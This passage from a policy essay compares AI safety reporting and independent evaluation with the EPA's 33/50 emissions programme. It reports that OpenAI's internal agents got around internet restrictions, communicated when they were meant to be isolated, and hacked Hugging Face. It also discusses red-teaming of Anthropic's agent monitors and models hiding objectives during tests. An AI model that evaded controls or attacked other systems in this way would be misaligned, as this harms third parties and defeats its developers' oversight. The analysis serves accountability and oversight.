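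Changes to safety frameworks can have much the same effect as paper reductions. If a developer removes a number from a threshold, the threshold may become easier to stay under, although the developer's models are no safer. As with a factory's new estimating method, the change may still be an honest improvement, because early thresholds were often guesses. Outsiders need to be able to see the change and allow for it. GAO could adjust the national figures for the change in reporting ammonium sulphate because it knew what had changed and by how many pounds. A redline shows what changed in a safety framework, but it doesn't provide a comparable quantity to subtract.

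Vague pledges were common in 33/50 as well. EPA couldn't calculate a result for 515 members (40%). But those companies' factories still had to file TRI reports, so outsiders could check whether a particular plant was releasing less. When an AI developer promises to "prioritize" research on risks to society, outsiders usually have no such record to check.

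## What outside evaluators found inside AI companies

In 2026 a few outsiders saw internal records that aren't available for the public scores, and could compare some of them with what the companies had said. Most of these people worked for METR, the organisation that had proposed safety frameworks in 2023. In an embedded assessment, the closest form of this work, evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Before these assessments, outside evaluators had mostly tested models remotely, which can show how a model behaves but not how well its developer supervises it.

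### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside the company. Anthropic had already described many of these systems in a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, so Rein was partly testing the company's public claims. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions.

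According to 4o4-ai's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, which summarises METR's account, Rein found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the company's main claims. That is mildly reassuring, but Rein worked alone for three weeks on a subset of the systems and could easily have missed other vulnerabilities.

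At about this time, METR was also running a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text in which they reason before acting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

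### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

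The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that week as the period OpenAI asked them to examine. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training and a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

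OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their independent account of part of the incident is useful, but it does not verify OpenAI's report.

The investigators also had less access than an employee would. They couldn't query the main model involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They could get data from OpenAI's infrastructure only by asking staff. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search.

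The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company can mislead an evaluator with genuine documents by choosing which ones to hand over, and a random sample is a good way to catch that. The check was imperfect here because the messages also came from OpenAI.

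The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One marked restriction limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

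METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. The staff stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator that needs a company's invitation to do its work has a reason to be tactful even if the company doesn't pay it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. OpenAI let the investigators back twice and gave them more data than it had first offered, but unlike a US airline in a crash investigation,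 it could have refused.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's longest investigation was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models.

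METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer or another model can grade. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

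Including other developers' models lowered the estimated acceleration to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. In the same example, if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, a rise of 19 points is an acceleration of 1.4 times. The same problem arises in emissions data when a factory gets its baseline wrong. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

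METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, a judgement it called substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen by only about 20% without the extra help from AI. Despite its uncertainty, this is a more direct attempt to identify the cause than anyone can make from a company's published documents.

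Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that progress on messier tasks may have been slower and that there was some disagreement within METR's team. They also report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back.

### What the August report understated

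Anthropic had published its own assessment of these risks in August. METR also read a private version, which made this the clearest case so far of an outsider comparing a developer's public claim with its internal evidence.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

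METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording was not necessarily false, since the estimate of 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not know how close the estimate was to 2.

METR's later finding that progress had doubled doesn't prove the August statement wrong. The finding covers improvement from all causes and uses data up to October, whereas Anthropic's statement was about AI's effect on its research at an earlier date. The evidence that the August report understated the acceleration comes mainly from the report's private version.

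METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic deliberately treated a borderline result as a pass.

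METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the answers.

### What Anthropic removed

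Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

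METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one gap is the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Outsiders mostly have to take METR's word for the finding that nothing was holding Anthropic back, which is one of the most worrying in the assessment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

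Anthropic's reason has some merit. If its internal data would help competitors speed up their own research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but Anthropic has also refused to show it to legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepting METR's conclusions but declining to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

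Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress should subpoena the material. That would at least settle who decides what lawmakers can see.

### Promises of permanent access

While METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay of 12 September that every leading developer should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether each developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

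Anthropic soon started giving a METR team this access, according to *An update on independent evaluators*, which the company published on 15 October 2026. The team was to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

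METR's six-person team has desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's conclusions. But it can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). The November assessment shows how much redaction can matter even when the conclusions are published.

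OpenAI's follow-up is harder to judge. By December, METR had listed on its website a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents, similar to the one at Anthropic in March. That may partly fulfil Altman's promise. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's promise as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement.

### Proposals for routine audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a more ambitious plan in January. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against the relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses AI internally, instead of one model at a time.

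The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

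By that standard, METR's November assessment went well beyond ordinary model tests, because it compared a public report with the private one. But it covered a single question, and METR would have struggled to detect a determined effort to mislead it.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they asked for. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If the developer did not deal with a serious problem, evaluators could take it to the board and, as the evaluation system matured, to a government body.

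Under Gujarat's reform of pollution audits, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and second teams repeated some of the measurements. For AI, the table covers who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether a second team repeats their measurements, and who controls publication.

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who may redact | Who repeats the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | No second outside team |
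| METR's November assessment | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | No second outside team |
| Brundage and colleagues | Companies, under standard terms to stop them shopping for a lenient auditor | Open, with a search for alternatives to payment by the company | Auditors and companies, but boards and some regulators could see full reports | A body that oversees auditors |
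| Charnock and colleagues | The developer, with safeguards for independence | Left to terms agreed in advance | The developer, within narrow limits | The same evaluators, continuously |

Both proposals are strongest on redaction. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Evaluators would have to say whether the missing material affected their conclusions, which METR already does. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose giving some regulators the full report, which would avoid the position the Commons committee was in.

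Neither proposal takes the choice of evaluator entirely away from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would compensate with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from being too lenient. But overseeing an auditor is a weaker check than repeating its work. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible where possible, so a second team could in principle rerun some of them, though an interview or a judgement about safety culture would be much harder to repeat.

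### Independence, secrecy and staffing

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash but accepts tokens, which are worth money. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that was funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. The objection Gyges considers least serious is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a company can't opt out of legally required oversight.

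METR's record partly answers the objection that it is a captured evaluator. It publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, the second time only weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Its headline finding was less awkward for Anthropic, since investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast. METR's reliance on free tokens would also be fairly easy to fix. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the credits it used at OpenAI would have cost less than 1% of that. The objection that companies can revoke access has no similar answer while the arrangement is voluntary.

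Developers worry more about trade secrets. Evaluators who work in a company's offices will come across sensitive information, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures would reduce leaks, but they don't settle the harder question of what evaluators can publish. Companies may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on procedures for publication and legal disclosure, which would make the consequences of such a finding more predictable but wouldn't remove them.

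Evaluators can be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is one of the better arguments for working on site, where evaluators can examine confidential material without copying it to their own computers.

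The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting more auditors and letting organisations pool their expertise. Anthropic's use of several evaluators is a start, and METR's new funding should help it to hire. But funding can't immediately increase the number of people who understand frontier models and don't already have close ties to the companies that build them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. There are barely enough evaluators for one team, and a second team checking METR's work would also need access, expertise and repeatable tests.

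## Features of emissions reporting that AI would need

METR could examine internal records at Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies gave it access, on agreed terms. The economists who studied 33/50 did not need permission, because the law already required thousands of companies, whether or not they had joined the programme, to report comparable figures to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Three US states and the European Union now have reporting laws for AI developers too. Whether researchers could use reports made under these laws to show that a safety pledge had worked depends on how many of the TRI's useful features the laws share, and on whether they add the independent measurement that the TRI lacked.

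### What the 1986 law required

Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act created the TRI. In the 33/50 years, it applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. Each plant had to send EPA and its state a separate form for each listed chemical it made, processed or used above a threshold amount, by 1 July of the next year. Companies with several plants filed separately for each one. Anyone could petition EPA to add a chemical to the list or remove one.

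A senior manager had to certify that each form was accurate and complete, but plants could estimate their releases, so the manager was often vouching only for a reasonable estimate. A company could keep a chemical's name secret to protect its business if it justified this to EPA and still reported the quantity.

A company that failed to file could be fined up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. Citizens could also sue companies that hadn't filed. In 1998 the Supreme Court narrowed this right in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, ruling that an environmental group could not sue over late forms that a company had since submitted. Congress also told EPA to put the reported figures in a public computer database.

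The reporting threshold for making or processing a chemical fell from 75,000 pounds for 1987 to 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. As a result, a plant that processed 30,000 pounds of toluene every year was missing from the 33/50 programme's 1988 baseline but appeared in later totals. This made the reduction look smaller, though probably not by much, whereas most of the known distortions in the data exaggerated the programme's success.

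### How publication affected companies

The TRI set no limits on releases, so its influence depended on how people reacted to the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that when EPA published the first figures in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. On the day of publication, companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value, relative to what general market movements would predict.

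In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

Konar and Cohen's result is good evidence that publication put pressure on companies, but it has limits. Share prices respond to surprises, and later figures could not be as surprising as the first. They measured emissions with the TRI itself, and a company whose shares had just fallen had a strong reason to revisit its estimates. Shares may also have fallen furthest at companies whose first figures were unusually high or wrong, and those figures would have tended to come down anyway.

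Investors and journalists could react to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) because it gave them a number for each company, and no AI law yet does that. Even with such a number, investor pressure might be weaker in AI. A bad safety figure from Google DeepMind, for example, might barely move the shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising.

### The AI laws

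California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. The legislature had found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inadequate and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (*California SB 53*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). New York amended its own law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

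Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its law as the first in any state to require an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so no developer has had to undergo an audit yet.

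The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Every developer of a frontier model must report "critical safety incidents".

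The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice gives them one way to comply. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

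| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public learns about incidents | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | Companies report to regulators in confidence |
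| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent tests of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

A federal law could replace parts of the state rules, because all three states let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the news site Transformer.

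### Who has to report

Like the TRI, the AI laws apply regardless of pledges. They cover every developer above the thresholds, including those that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so a company can no longer avoid scrutiny by staying out of voluntary schemes.

Few companies are above the thresholds. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Most of the obvious candidates have already signed some set of voluntary commitments, so even perfect reports would leave researchers with almost no non-signatories to compare with signatories. Researchers could follow a single developer over time, but they could not estimate the average effect of a pledge, as economists tried to do for 33/50.

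A size threshold spares small companies the work of reporting, but it also means that releases or incidents can disappear from the figures without stopping. In the TRI, a factory's solvent releases disappeared when a slight fall in its use of the solvent took it below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage AI developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold but don't require it. A developer that replaced a large model with a smaller one of similar ability could therefore stop reporting its incidents, even if they continued at the same rate.

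A fixed computing threshold also means something different each year. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass this mark within a few years, most of them far from the most advanced. Developers are also learning to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model just under the threshold could be more dangerous than an older one above it. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. Updating a threshold may be sensible, but figures collected after each change can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

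The TRI's reporting unit was one chemical at one plant in one year. This let researchers follow the same plant over time, and it stopped a company from hiding one plant's high releases in a company-wide average. The closest AI equivalent is the transparency report that a developer publishes with each new model. But the same model may power a public chatbot, a coding product and thousands of agents inside the company, each with different risks. A separate figure for each use of each model would be more informative.

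Incidents are even harder to divide into units. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could count that as one incident, as 700, or as one for each system the agents entered. The state laws require the date of each incident and a short description, but they don't specify where one incident ends and the next begins.

### AI has no pound

The biggest difference between toxic releases and AI risk is that AI risk has no common unit. EPA could add up the pounds released by every factory and compare the total with a national goal. The AI laws standardise the topics that developers must write about, but don't require any measure of safety that readers could add up or compare.

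AI reporting is difficult partly because many of the properties people worry about aren't directly visible. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during the test behaves just like one that never had it. If both would pass equally often, an evaluator can't use a pass to tell them apart. Emissions tests don't have this problem, because toluene doesn't behave differently when someone measures it.

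Seth and Sankarapu call the resulting mismatch an "audit gap". They rank outsiders' access on a five-step scale, from watching a model's behaviour up to access with the powers of the state. A law has a gap if checking its claims would need more access than independent evaluators can routinely get. All seven of the laws and agreements they examine most closely have a gap for at least one claim, and the gap for California's SB 53 is among the worst. SB 53 has its own penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu write that California dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, SB 1047.

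One proposed remedy is to let evaluators look inside models. They could use a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that accuracy wouldn't give regulators a reliable count. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that flagged 1% of honest answers would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Evaluators would also need access to the model's internals, which current laws don't guarantee.

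The argument applies most strongly to claims that something dangerous is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or put a limit on some kinds of bias. EPA's claim about 33/50 was also more modest than a claim of absence, since it said that releases had halved, not that no factory was secretly dumping waste. An AI developer could make a similar claim about how often some visible failure happens, and outsiders could in principle check it.

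Tests also become outdated as models get better at some tasks, learn the answers to published tests and find new ways to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator plants simulated misconduct among a developer's internal agents each year. Last year's monitoring system missed 10% of it. This year the evaluator adds subtler tricks that newer agents have learned, and the current system misses 30%. Because the test is harder, the higher miss rate doesn't show that monitoring has got worse.

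When a test changes, running the old and new tests on both the old and new systems keeps the results comparable. For example, if the old system misses 10% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and the new system misses 5% and 30%, then misses fell by half on the old test and by a quarter on the new one. Each figure compares the systems on the same test, though neither is the single correct measure of improvement. This method requires developers to keep old systems working and evaluators to keep old tests secret, and it becomes less useful as the old tests become irrelevant.

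### What regulators could count instead

Serious incidents are the most obvious candidate, because the laws already require developers to report them. They are also closer to actual harm than a test score is. However, the three states define a critical safety incident very narrowly. It must involve one of the following:

- someone gaining access to, changing or stealing a model's weights, if this causes death or injury;
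- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the first three categories, since there are no reports that it hurt anyone or did damage on that scale. It would fit the fourth only if the agents' behaviour counted as deception and showed a high enough risk. The official count might therefore omit one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

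Such a narrow definition also produces numbers too small to show a trend. Suppose critical incidents happen independently and average four a year, and a pledge then halves the rate. There is about a 27% chance that the count in the year after the pledge will be no lower than in the year before. If the pledge does nothing, there is about a 43% chance that the count will fall anyway. Regulators would need many years of data to tell whether the pledge worked, and by then the models would be very different.

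Including near misses would produce larger numbers, but the count would depend on how closely developers monitor their systems. A developer with poor monitoring might report none even if a careful one would have found hundreds. If a pledge led a developer to improve its monitoring, its count would probably rise at first. The TRI had a milder version of this problem, since factories that began measuring their emissions properly sometimes found more than they had estimated.

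Reports of security breaches have the same weakness, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. The state laws also wouldn't require a developer to report the theft of a powerful model's weights under that category if nobody got hurt. This is a strange omission, because the danger lies mostly in what the thief might do later. It would be more useful to count every confirmed case of unauthorised access to model weights, whatever the consequences. Regulators could publish the number and keep the technical details secret.

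The share of new models that outsiders test before release would be relatively easy to check, because the evaluators could confirm their tests. Large developers in California must already disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. But the share would measure testing rather than safety, and a developer could raise it by having outsiders run a quick test on every minor update. To be useful, the figure would have to count only tests that meet a minimum standard of depth.

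Planted tests like those in the monitoring example are the most promising of these candidates. An outsider decides how many simulated violations to plant, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the company looks for real ones. The result is a percentage that evaluators can measure again the following year. David Rein's work on Anthropic's monitoring systems shows that an outsider can run tests of this general kind inside a company. But a planted test covers only one safeguard and provides little evidence about whether a released model could help someone make a weapon.

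These could not be combined into a single total like the one for 33/50, because a developer might have fewer breaches but worse monitoring, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Publishing several figures separately would be better than combining them into an index whose weights someone could adjust.

### Definitions that stay the same

EPA could compare 1995 with 1988 because the list of 17 chemicals didn't change and most of the reporting rules were stable. Where the rules did change, as for ammonium sulphate, GAO could calculate the effect. AI reporting has a reasonable start on consistent definitions, since the three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. But the whistleblower section of California's law uses a slightly different definition, which also covers the theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage, so the same theft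 could count as a critical safety incident in one part of the law and not in another.

AI incident reporting still lacks a baseline. California must publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. These summaries will come too late to show what changed after developers signed the White House pledges in 2023. They could serve as a baseline for future pledges if the definitions stay the same long enough to allow comparison.

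Suppose developers report 200 incidents in the first year and 100 in the second, and announce that they have halved the number. Between the two years, a regulator narrowed the definition of an incident, which removed 40 cases. One product also moved to a smaller model below the reporting threshold, which removed another 30.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 200 | 100 |
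| Incidents that the narrower definition leaves out | 0 | 40 |
| Incidents involving the product now below the threshold | 0 | 30 |
| Total under the first year's rules | 200 | 170 |

Under the first year's rules, incidents fell from 200 to 170, a drop of 15% rather than 50%. The second year's rules can also be applied to both years. If the excluded cases were equally common in the first year, the total fell from 130 to 100, or 23%. This percentage is higher because it leaves out cases that did not decline. The 15% figure is the better measure of whether AI became safer overall, because the excluded incidents still happened.

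Growth in use could also affect the comparison. If people used the products twice as much in the second year, the 170 incidents would be equivalent to 85 at the first year's level of use, so the rate would have fallen by more than half. Factories had to report changes in their output alongside their releases, and AI developers would need to report something similar, such as the number of hours their agents worked. Readers would need the rate to judge whether the products are getting safer to use, and the total to judge how much harm people face.

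Making these corrections would require a record of each incident, including the product involved and the rule that made the incident reportable. An anonymised yearly total would show only the fall from 200 to 100.

The same applies to changes in developers' safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois require a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed, but an outsider checking it needs a list of what changed. The EU code requires each update to come with a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed, but it doesn't require an entry for every commitment. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a document with a different text under the same web address or version number. A public archive of every version, with each change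 marked, would cost little and remove most of this problem.

### Who can see the reports

The Toxics Release Inventory named each plant and gave its figures, so a neighbour, journalist or investor could look them up. The AI laws make frameworks and transparency reports public but keep incident reports secret. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, exempts both incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public disclosure. California and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public will get only yearly incident summaries that don't name companies.

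California's legislature explained that incident reports could contain information that threatens public safety or interferes with the response to an incident. This is a fair reason to withhold details, because a report that explains how a model got around its controls could help people misuse it, whereas nobody could do much harm by knowing how many pounds of toluene a factory released. But it doesn't explain why the state should withhold the number of incidents at each company after they are resolved.

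If incident reports were anonymous, researchers couldn't match the incidents to companies' pledges, so they couldn't tell whether a company that promised to improve had done so. Nor would a company face the pressure described by Hamilton and by Konar and Cohen, because investors wouldn't know which company had done badly. A yearly count of incidents for each developer, with the technical details removed, would solve most of these problems.

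The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily. The other states have no such requirement. The format would help researchers collect the summaries, but it won't make them comparable, since each developer still chooses its own tests and thresholds.

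### Penalties for not reporting

The TRI penalised companies for missing or false forms, but not for high releases. This removed one reason to under-report legal releases, though companies still had bad publicity to fear. The 33/50 programme benefited because companies that missed their targets faced no penalty but still had to submit the figures that showed it.

The state AI laws also punish developers that fail to report incidents or publish the required documents. But they go further than the TRI by punishing developers that break their own frameworks. This gives some legal force to previously voluntary promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a precise threshold risks a penalty for crossing it, whereas a breach of a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to prove.

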